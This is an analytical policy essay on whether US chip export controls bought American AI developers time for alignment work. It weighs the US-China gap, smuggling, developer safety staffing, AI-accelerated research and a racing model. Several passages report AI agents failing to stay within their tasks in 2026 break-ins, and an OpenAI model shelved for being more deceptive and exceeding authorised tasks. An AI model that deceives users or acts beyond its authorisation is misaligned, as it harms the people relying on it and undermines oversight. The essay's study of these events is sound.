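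Newspapers usually give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. Bloomberg Intelligence had it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7% gap from Stanford's AI Index in April. These percentages can't be converted into months, because two models that both get nearly everything right will have close scores even if they are far apart on harder work. In CAISI's tests, V4 came within three points of GPT-5.5 on a mathematics competition but fell 34 points short on PortBench.

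On July 23, the day the 6% figure came out, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. In 41 other hacking tasks, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The tests cover only a small part of hacking, but they suggest that a model can come close to the best in a general ranking and still be well behind at a dangerous skill.

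A fair range for the US lead over China in released models in 2026 is four to eight months. These figures exclude unreleased models, where the lead could be longer or shorter. CFR suspects that the gap is widening, because American companies use AI to speed up their own research.

### What a shortage of compute costs in time

The gap between the United States and China is much larger in compute than in test scores. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Such shares are based on where the chips are or who owns them, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. For example, a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia has more compute than China's share implies.

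*Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group study from December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in 2027, from six times to 12 times. This assumes that Washington would stop smuggling, police remote access and withdraw the licences for H200 chips.

A crude model turns such ratios into months. Suppose that leading developers quadruple the compute behind their best models every year, and that nothing else affects how good a model is. Then:

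months behind = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(4)

A sixfold disadvantage comes to 15.5 months and a twelvefold one to 21.5, so strict enforcement would add six months to the American lead. But Chinese models are only four to eight months behind, perhaps half the predicted gap or less. Efficient methods and distillation probably account for much of the difference, and a national total is a poor guide to how many chips one company uses for one model. If the effect of strict enforcement shrinks in the same proportion, it would add perhaps three months.

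It is hard to estimate how much time the controls have already bought, because that depends on what Chinese developers would have done with free access to chips. They would still have had less money than their American rivals. American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in the Stanford figures that Caixin Global reported, and Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The controls caused part of this revenue gap, since a company that is short of chips can serve fewer customers. A lack of talent explains less of China's lag, as China accounts for 41% of top papers in the same Stanford figures.

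Comparing the gap before and after the controls would help, but Epoch's series begins in 2023, after the first rule took effect.

If free trade would have given Chinese developers twice the compute they have now, the formula gives at most six months of time bought, or about three after the same discount. If Chinese developers would have been level with American ones without the controls, the controls bought the whole gap of four to eight months. The figure can be higher only if China would now be ahead. The controls may have bought almost no time if money and a head start explain the American lead. A few months seems most likely, mainly because of what Chinese developers report about chips.

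### Smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation

The controls have been much weaker in practice than on paper. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. The researchers used two methods. In one, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and assumed that most smuggling goes unnoticed. In the other, they multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by how much each one sells. The two results are fairly close, at about 530,000 and 700,000, but the plausible range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

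Trade records support this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. By the crude formula above, losing a third of its compute would put China at most three and a half months further behind.

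Renting chips may matter more than smuggling them. King (2026) calculates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60% to China's compute. This was generally legal until November 2026, so it was a gap in the rules rather than a failure to enforce them.

Efficiency gains have also offset part of the shortage. Chatham House attributes DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data (training text written by a model) rather than to the most advanced chips. Amodei answered that an efficient method helps whoever has the most chips. That is right if both countries have the method. But if the shortage pushed Chinese engineers to find methods they would otherwise have found later, or not at all, the controls have undone some of their own effect.

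Unlike the other leaks, distillation brings China no chips, but it lets Chinese labs make better models with the chips they have. When OpenAI and Anthropic block it, the American lead may grow, but that growth doesn't count as time bought by chip controls. News reports often fail to separate the two effects. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had missed the planned date for its next flagship, GLM-5.5. One of its sources attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Only a possible second delay would count as time bought by the controls. The same source said that Z.AI had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but that the new limits on rented compute could push the release into early 2027 or later.

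### What Chinese developers say about chips

Chinese developers have complained about access to chips for years. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Wang Qi, a Tencent cloud executive, said in 2025 that shortages could slow the adoption of AI by making it scarcer or more expensive to run. That year, DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after its R1 model became popular, presumably because it lacked chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reported that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model.

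The most specific evidence comes from people familiar with Moonshot, who told reporters that the company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute (The Business Times). If every release brings the same improvement, a company that goes from two releases a year to one will be six months behind its old pace after a year. It will fall behind by less if the longer gaps allow bigger improvements in each release.

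This is one company's forecast, reported by anonymous sources, about a complete cut-off that may never happen. Moonshot has been looking for alternatives, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says it mainly wanted chips for inference, though it also asked about training clusters. Still, the forecast is hard to reconcile with the idea that chips make no difference, because a Chinese company that wants customers and investors has little reason to exaggerate how much American rules can hurt it.

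The best counter-evidence is media reports, cited by AI Frontiers, that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused. But AI Frontiers blames state-owned firms that built data centres and ran them badly. An idle cluster in the wrong place, without the right software or staff, doesn't help Moonshot train a model.

### Can the controls fail and the time still be misspent?

Some Chinese commentators, such as Ma Jihua, say that the United States cannot hold China back, while others complain that it is holding China back and racing ahead. These views contradict each other only if the first means that the controls have had no effect on Chinese frontier models. Few people who call the controls a failure mean that. More often they mean that China is still making progress, and a country can progress quickly and still be four months behind where it would have been without the controls.

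The two claims can also be about different things. Chinese models are now widely used, partly because anyone can run the open ones on American chips outside China. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage also gives its competitors a platform to spread. Someone who cares about market share can fairly say the controls have not worked, even while the same controls delay the next large training run. The buying-time argument is about that training run, so the spread of existing Chinese models is weak evidence against it.

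AI Frontiers concluded in mid-2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models but might have limited how many people Chinese companies could serve. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that 100,000 H200 chips would in theory let DeepSeek serve over 800 million users a month. If the controls limit only the number of users Chinese companies can serve, they have bought hardly any time for alignment, which weakens the complaint that the US is misspending that time. But the distinction between serving users and improving models is getting weaker, because once AI systems do much of the research, a company that can run fewer of them will also improve its models more slowly.

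A third possibility is that the controls don't slow China, but alarm about China speeds up the United States. Suppose an American company would have reached some dangerous level of capability in month 16 and a Chinese company in month 20. The campaign for chip controls doesn't delay the Chinese company, but the alarm it creates leads the US government to loosen rules and speed up permits, so the American company gets there in month 12. The American lead doubles from four months to eight, but alignment researchers have four fewer months to work before that level is reached. If the American company used all of its extra lead to wait, it would only be back at month 16.

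In that case the critics would be right on both counts, which is the most damaging version of their argument. Trump and Johnson lent it some support when they used China to argue against restraint. But it is difficult to tell how much of the American pace comes from fear of China and how much from the hope of profit, and Trump and Johnson might well have said the same things without chip controls.

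Critics can also consistently argue that the controls don't work and that, if they did, the Americans would waste the time gained. But the second claim is then a prediction about what Americans would do, so these critics can't support it by pointing to months the Americans have already gained and wasted.

CFR expects China's chip shortage to get worse because demand for compute is growing much faster than Huawei can increase production. If CFR is right, the controls may have bought little time by 2025 but could buy a good deal by 2028. Someone who called them a failure in 2025 and someone who warns about how Americans will use the time in 2028 could then both be right.

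### Borrowing time from later years

Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others argue that tighter controls only push China to make its own chips sooner. If they are right, the controls lengthen the US lead now but shorten it later. Nvidia would like to sell to China, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips seemed to come out faster as the controls tightened, and that developers were adapting more models to run on them. Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

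Beijing, however, has pursued self-reliance even when American chips were available. After Washington reopened H20 sales in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, and in January 2026 Chinese customs officials initially blocked the H200, according to TIME. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, raises the possibility that China is refusing these chips to bargain for better ones. Either way, more American sales would not necessarily make China give up on developing its own chips.

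China's ability to make the chips it wants is also limited. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output depends partly on foreign high-bandwidth memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch assumes the stockpile will run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

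The controls on chipmaking machines are a large part of the reason. Without American pressure on the Netherlands, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the kind that prints the finest circuits, in 2019. According to AI Frontiers, SMIC could then have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. Banning chip sales gives Chinese buyers a reason to support Huawei, but the machine controls limit what Huawei can deliver. The self-reliance argument is therefore strong against chip controls alone but much weaker against the two together.

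Rhodium Group's scenarios show how much this could affect the US lead in compute over Chinese firms by 2030. Each figure is US compute in that scenario divided by Chinese firms' compute.

| US policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with China renting through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

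Strict enforcement looks better in both columns, but Huang claims that strictness makes Chinese production grow fast. If he is right, strict controls with fast growth should be compared with looser controls with slow growth, and in 2030 the American advantage is five times in both cases. Strict controls would still give the United States a larger advantage in 2027, 12 times instead of seven, so the country would gain time in the late 2020s but lose that gain by 2030.

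Strictly speaking, the controls borrow time only if China ends up with more compute in the 2030s than it would have had under a looser policy. That could happen if Chinese chip factories, once built, kept expanding faster than they otherwise would have. People who expect the dangerous period to come before 2030 can accept that risk. If it comes in the mid-2030s instead, the controls could shorten the US lead when the country most needs it.

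## What American developers did with the time

If chip controls have given American developers a few extra months, the companies' conduct should show whether they used any of that time for alignment. A developer can put more people, money or chips into alignment research, or delay a training run or a release until its safety work is ready. These measures reduce its lead by very different amounts. A company keeps its whole lead if it hires fifty alignment researchers with new money, but loses some of it if it moves fifty people from its next model to alignment. A large safety budget is therefore weak evidence that a company has given up any of its lead for safety.

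The best measure would be the number of alignment problems solved, but researchers have no agreed way to count them. The break-ins of summer 2026 suggest that developers still had not solved at least one basic problem, getting AI agents to stick to their task. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that incidents similar to the one at Hugging Face, but less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

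### Staff, money and chips

Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) gives a rough count from March of about 373 full-time safety staff at four leading companies with more than 11,000 employees combined, or 3.4%. OpenAI had around 200 of them, and xAI had two or three. Such a count misses engineers who work on safety part of the time, and it dates quickly. Anthropic had around 3,000 employees by May, ten times as many as in December 2023, according to an organisation chart by Palazzolo of The Information. Its safety teams could have grown fivefold over that period and still have halved as a share of the company.

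Anthropic and OpenAI have recently shifted their recruiting toward sales. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles in about a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. But a company with many new customers needs salespeople regardless of its views on safety, and job adverts show only where it wants to grow.

No leading American developer seems to publish what it spends on alignment research. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows that the company had $131 billion on hand and had committed roughly $800 billion to compute, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Paying a thousand more alignment researchers $1 million each would cost $1 billion a year, less than 1% of that cash. Money evidently doesn't limit alignment research at Anthropic, and the company doesn't need a longer lead over China to pay for more of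 it.

Chips are scarcer, so how developers divide compute between safety and capability work would reveal more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of how much compute five large American developers use for research and for inference, but those categories don't separate alignment experiments from other research. METR had planned to examine the split at Anthropic in autumn 2026. Anthropic dropped that part of the work midway, before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superintelligence, but it disbanded the team less than a year later.

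In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), outside reviewers graded the companies' safety practices more broadly. OpenAI leads on risk assessment because it runs a wider range of tests and works with more outside testers. The three companies that received failing grades were xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. xAI benefits from the chip controls as much as OpenAI does, so the lead over China does not by itself explain why OpenAI was more careful.

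### How fast the models are improving

Bot Mutiny reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

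The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of test scores. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than its competitors' are. The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump when Mythos appeared. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement,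 the use of AI to build better AI.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Chips still matter, because the AI systems that help with the research also run on them.

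Readers cannot check much of this. According to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more capability a company gets from the same compute) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that publication "could accelerate other AI developers". A company would give that reason whether it wanted to slow the field or keep its trade secrets. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

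In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, the company thought it plausible that the factor was above 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure just below 2, at 1.97, from one of the private indicators. Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

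Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, not only at Anthropic. This self-improvement is still partial. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that without human help, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might.

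American developers have also released models quickly. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. But release dates are a poor guide to the pace of research, because a company can split the same progress across more models.

The acceleration could easily cancel out the time gained from chip controls. Suppose a dangerous level of capability was 24 months away at Anthropic's old pace. At twice that pace, it is 12 months away. If the controls gained three months and the company uses all of them to wait, it reaches that level in month 15, nine months earlier than at the old pace.

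Speed alone doesn't show that developers were racing, because researchers would have used better AI tools even without rivals. Anthropic's filing is stronger evidence of racing than METR's figures. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

### Delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up a finished product over alignment problems, as the buying-time argument predicts. But it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited two months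 at most. Shelving a release also doesn't stop a company's researchers from working on the next model.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance the frontier to alignment and related projects. That is more than 3% of its headcount in May, about the same share of staff that Olson had found working on safety at four companies. The move is also the clearest example of an American developer trading speed for safety, because these employees would otherwise have been making models more capable.

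*Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety and security have not improved enough by January. The analyst Luria had proposed that the company go six months without pretraining, about four times as long, to prove that it meant to slow down.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause does more to stop people from misusing a model than to make the model pursue the right goals. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this waiting period an experiment and "a first small step".

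In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project used its computer model of AI progress to estimate how much the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

Two or three days is only 5% to 7% of the 42-day delay. Lifland attributes this to Anthropic continuing its research. Until January, its researchers can keep testing new methods with smaller experiments and existing models. The large training run will then start with better methods than it would have had in November, so it should produce a better model and make up most of the lost time.

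The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic keeps it up, because it applies again to each new model. Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The table gives median estimates of how long each wait would delay three later stages of AI. The figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the others from Lifland.

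| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The total delay is less than the sum of the waits, because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently support it. All these figures depend on developers following the rule throughout the period when AI is rapidly improving AI, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

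Amodei wrote in September that an extra "year or two", used well, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. A delay of 37 days is between 5% and 10% of that time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), who wants Anthropic to stop rather than slow down, compares it to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

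These estimates measure how much later dangerous AI arrives, but the pretraining delay may do some good even if it hardly changes that date. If 100 people work on alignment for six weeks and then return to their old jobs, Anthropic gains about 12 person-years of safety work. It gains far more if they stay on alignment. Critics who treat the two to three days as the delay's whole value leave out this safety work.

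### Do safety and capability compete for the same time?

The complaint about racing assumes that time spent making models more capable is lost to safety. Amodei argues against this in his September essay. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then could not deceive, manipulate or hack to any significant degree. He compares slowing down to study their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

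If Amodei is right, some of the earlier rush produced the systems that alignment researchers now need. A company could use this reasoning to justify never slowing down, since the next model will always be more informative than the last. But his account also limits that argument, because if today's models already show the failures that matter, researchers have plenty to study without a stronger one.

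Some alignment work also improves products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's comparisons of a model's answers to train it toward the ones they prefer, began as research on getting AI to do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. The method then helped make ChatGPT a success, so a company racing for customers would have developed it anyway.

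The same overlap makes OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra harder to interpret. An agent that deceives its user or exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a bad product, so a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might have shelved it too. Research that customers never notice is better evidence of restraint. One example is research on whether a model would behave differently if it believed nobody was watching, because a model that hides such behaviour well would still sell.

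Alignment and capability work compete for people and chips. Anthropic could not have moved 100 engineers to alignment without taking them from something else, and a chip that runs an alignment experiment cannot run a capability experiment at the same time. The 14-day wait addresses this directly by letting alignment researchers use a new model while capability researchers cannot. But Anthropic decides which research counts as "aimed at improving the capabilities" of later models, and work on making agents reliable could be classified either way.

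They don't compete for calendar time in the same way, because both can go on at once. What matters is how much alignment work developers finish before dangerous systems arrive, which depends on how fast they do the work and how long they have:

alignment work done = alignment work per month × months remaining

In the example, a dangerous level of capability was 24 months away at the old pace and 12 months away at the new one. A company doing one unit of alignment work a month would have finished 24 units at the old pace. If AI also doubles the speed of alignment research, the company still finishes 24 units in 12 months. If AI makes alignment research only 1.3 times as fast, the company finishes about 16 units, a third less.

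There is reason to expect something like the lower figure, because METR found the acceleration on well-specified tasks, where a program can often check the answer. Much of alignment is hard because nobody knows how to write such a check. No one has published a comparable measurement for alignment research, so the size of the loss is a guess. But unless AI helps alignment as much as it helps capability, the acceleration reduces the amount of safety work done in time, even at a company that never cut its safety teams.

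### Did the lead over China produce any restraint?

The racing complaint fits most of the period since the first chip rule in October 2022. For nearly four years, American developers built stronger models as fast as they could, with a small share of their staff working on safety. The clearest exceptions came after August 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), however, Amodei says that Anthropic gave up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead at many points for the sake of its mission. He describes a "race to the top", in which a careful company attracts staff and customers until its competitors copy its methods.

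Some recent events support this. In September Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and later that month the White House Accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company has to stay near the front to set such an example, so its competitors also learn to race toward superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because what Amodei calls the top is still far from safe enough. Both effects are probably real, and nobody has measured which is larger.

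The lead over China does not seem to have caused the restraint. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, he said the acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him. OpenAI said it shelved its model because of the results of its alignment tests. By the measure newspapers usually cite, the gap between American and Chinese models was at a record low in October, after OpenAI decided to shelve its model and before Anthropic's delay.

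The lead may still have made restraint easier to defend. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's answer to the worry about China in his November essay is partly that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so he would presumably have been less willing to delay if Chinese developers had caught up. This is the best evidence that the chip controls improved safety at all, but it depends on a guess about what he would otherwise have done. The training delay also used up only two or three days of a lead of several months, by the AI Futures Project's estimate.

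In October Anthropic had told investors that it would admit the evaluators but would otherwise slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Five weeks later it delayed its next model even though there was no such effort.

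## Whether a lead over China lets a US company slow down

Others in the industry shared Anthropic's reluctance to slow down by itself. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement says that society may need the option to buy time, but that each company and each country faces intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Chip controls can ease the pressure on the country, but they do much less to ease it on a company whose nearest rivals are American.

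### A model of racing teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this kind of race mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so a weaker team can win by skipping precautions. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

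A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins and that team's AI works, the losing team gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, and the rival's enmity is e. If the rival lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, so the rival can expect

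s × (1 − e)

To overtake, the rival has to make up for its lower capability with lower safety. Its safety must be just under s − Δ, which is then its chance of building an AI that works and getting the full payoff of 1. Overtaking therefore gains it nothing as long as

s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader can be as safe as that without tempting the rival to cut corners. Safety cannot exceed 1, so

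leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ ÷ e

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the limit on the leader's safety level is 0.25. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the rival could expect 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 by staying behind, or about 0.3 by overtaking with a safety level just under 0.3, so it would overtake. At 0.25, both choices are worth 0.05 to the rival, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

In this model, the leader always chooses as much safety as its lead allows. This is premise 4 of the buying-time argument, the one Chinese critics dispute. Even under that assumption, a longer lead can fail to make anyone safer.

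### Adding an American rival

In the paper, every team has the same level of enmity, though according to a footnote the levels could differ. The following extension to two rivals with different levels is not in the paper, and its numbers are invented. The leader must leave neither rival a reason to overtake, so its safety level is the smallest of 1 and the two rivals' limits.

Suppose an American company leads a Chinese rival by 0.2 and an American rival by 0.05. The Chinese rival has an enmity of 0.8, while the American rival is less averse to losing and has an enmity of 0.4. The lead over the Chinese rival gives a limit of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and the lead over the American rival gives a limit of 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125.

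| Situation | Limit set by the Chinese rival | Limit set by the American rival | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Lead over China doubles to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Lead over China falls to 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Lead over the American rival doubles to 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A law stops the American rival from cutting corners | 0.25 | None | 0.25 |
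| The same law, and lead over China doubles to 0.4 | 0.5 | None | 0.5 |

Doubling the lead over China changes nothing by itself, because the American rival would overtake the leader if the leader became any more careful. With the law in place, doubling the lead raises the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.5. This is the strongest version of the case for chip controls, but it also depends on the law.

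The third row also supports the advocates. If the Chinese rival were as close as the American one, it would set the lower limit, because it minds losing more. In this example, the first 0.1 of lead over China makes the leader safer, but any further lead adds no safety until something restrains the American rival. Controls could therefore be worth having even if tightening them further did no good.

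Lower enmity helps as much as a longer lead. If the American rival's enmity fell from 0.4 to 0.2, its limit would double to 0.25. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging. They also find that when all teams know each other's capabilities, adding teams makes a disaster more likely, because the top two teams are then usually closer together. Their formula gives an 83% chance of disaster with two teams and 92% with five, if capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 1.

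Surprisingly, they also find that knowing less can make a race safer. With the same numbers, the chance of disaster falls to 75% when two teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. AI companies can judge from public test scores how close their rivals are, though only partly, because some models are unreleased.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, each team chooses its level of safety once, and then the race ends. A real company can go fast this year and slowly the next, so a company saving its lead to slow down later looks the same in the model as one that will never slow down. The model also cannot represent a rival that catches up by copying the leader.

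The model assumes that each increase in safety reduces speed by the same amount. But some safety work makes products better, and the "race to the top" that Amodei describes relies on it to attract staff too. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and says that after a few such conversations those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a company can gain capability by being careful, up to a point. But he also admits that Anthropic's being ahead "accelerates the field", which is a drawback of leading by example.

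In the model, all developers agree on how much risk remains at a given level of safety. Real developers disagree, and this may make a race more dangerous than hostility between them would. A rival that thinks the leader's precautions are pointless will see little risk in skipping them to overtake, even if it would be happy for the leader to win.

Even a company in third place could lose control of a dangerous system, and the first company to build AI that improves itself might not keep its advantage. One reader of the newsletter Strange Loop Canon argued that a competitor a few months behind would reach the same point a few months later, and that the company whose systems improved fastest from then on would win. Companies that believed this would have less reason to cut corners to be first.

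### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2026

The evidence on the gaps between the leading American companies is indirect, but it suggests that none of them could pause for half a year and expect to be in the lead when it resumed. OpenAI replaced its shelved model within about two months, and Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks that autumn. A customer unhappy with one company doesn't have to wait long for a new model from another.

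Anthropic seemed to be ahead commercially. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) described an "outright race" for market share and investors' money, which he said Anthropic was winning. The company had had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. This gives it more to lose from a delay, but also makes it better able to survive one. A company can lead in sales without leading in research, so we can't infer from Karpf's point how many months Anthropic could spare.

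Suppose the nearest American rival is one month behind the leader. If Chinese developers mind losing twice as much, as in the invented example, they set the lower limit only when they are within two months of the leader. This crudely treats months of lead as units of capability. The actual gap to China is four to eight months, and the controls probably account for a few of those. If they account for three, China would be one to five months behind without them. The controls would then have made American developers safer only if the gap without them would have been less than two months, and widening it beyond two months would have added no further safety.

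Other assumptions change the answer. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer who compared an Anthropic monopoly to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first, was describing an enmity close to 1. Few people at Google would probably put it that way, but founders who have left one another's companies on bad terms may mind losing to each other a great deal. The gap between American companies could also grow. If one company got much more out of AI-assisted research than the others, its lead over its American rivals might exceed the US lead over China, and Chinese rather than American competition would then limit how much it could slow down.

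Anthropic delayed training by six weeks but continued its research during that time, which is consistent with the company having little room to slow down. A company whose nearest American rival was a year behind could have stopped the research too.

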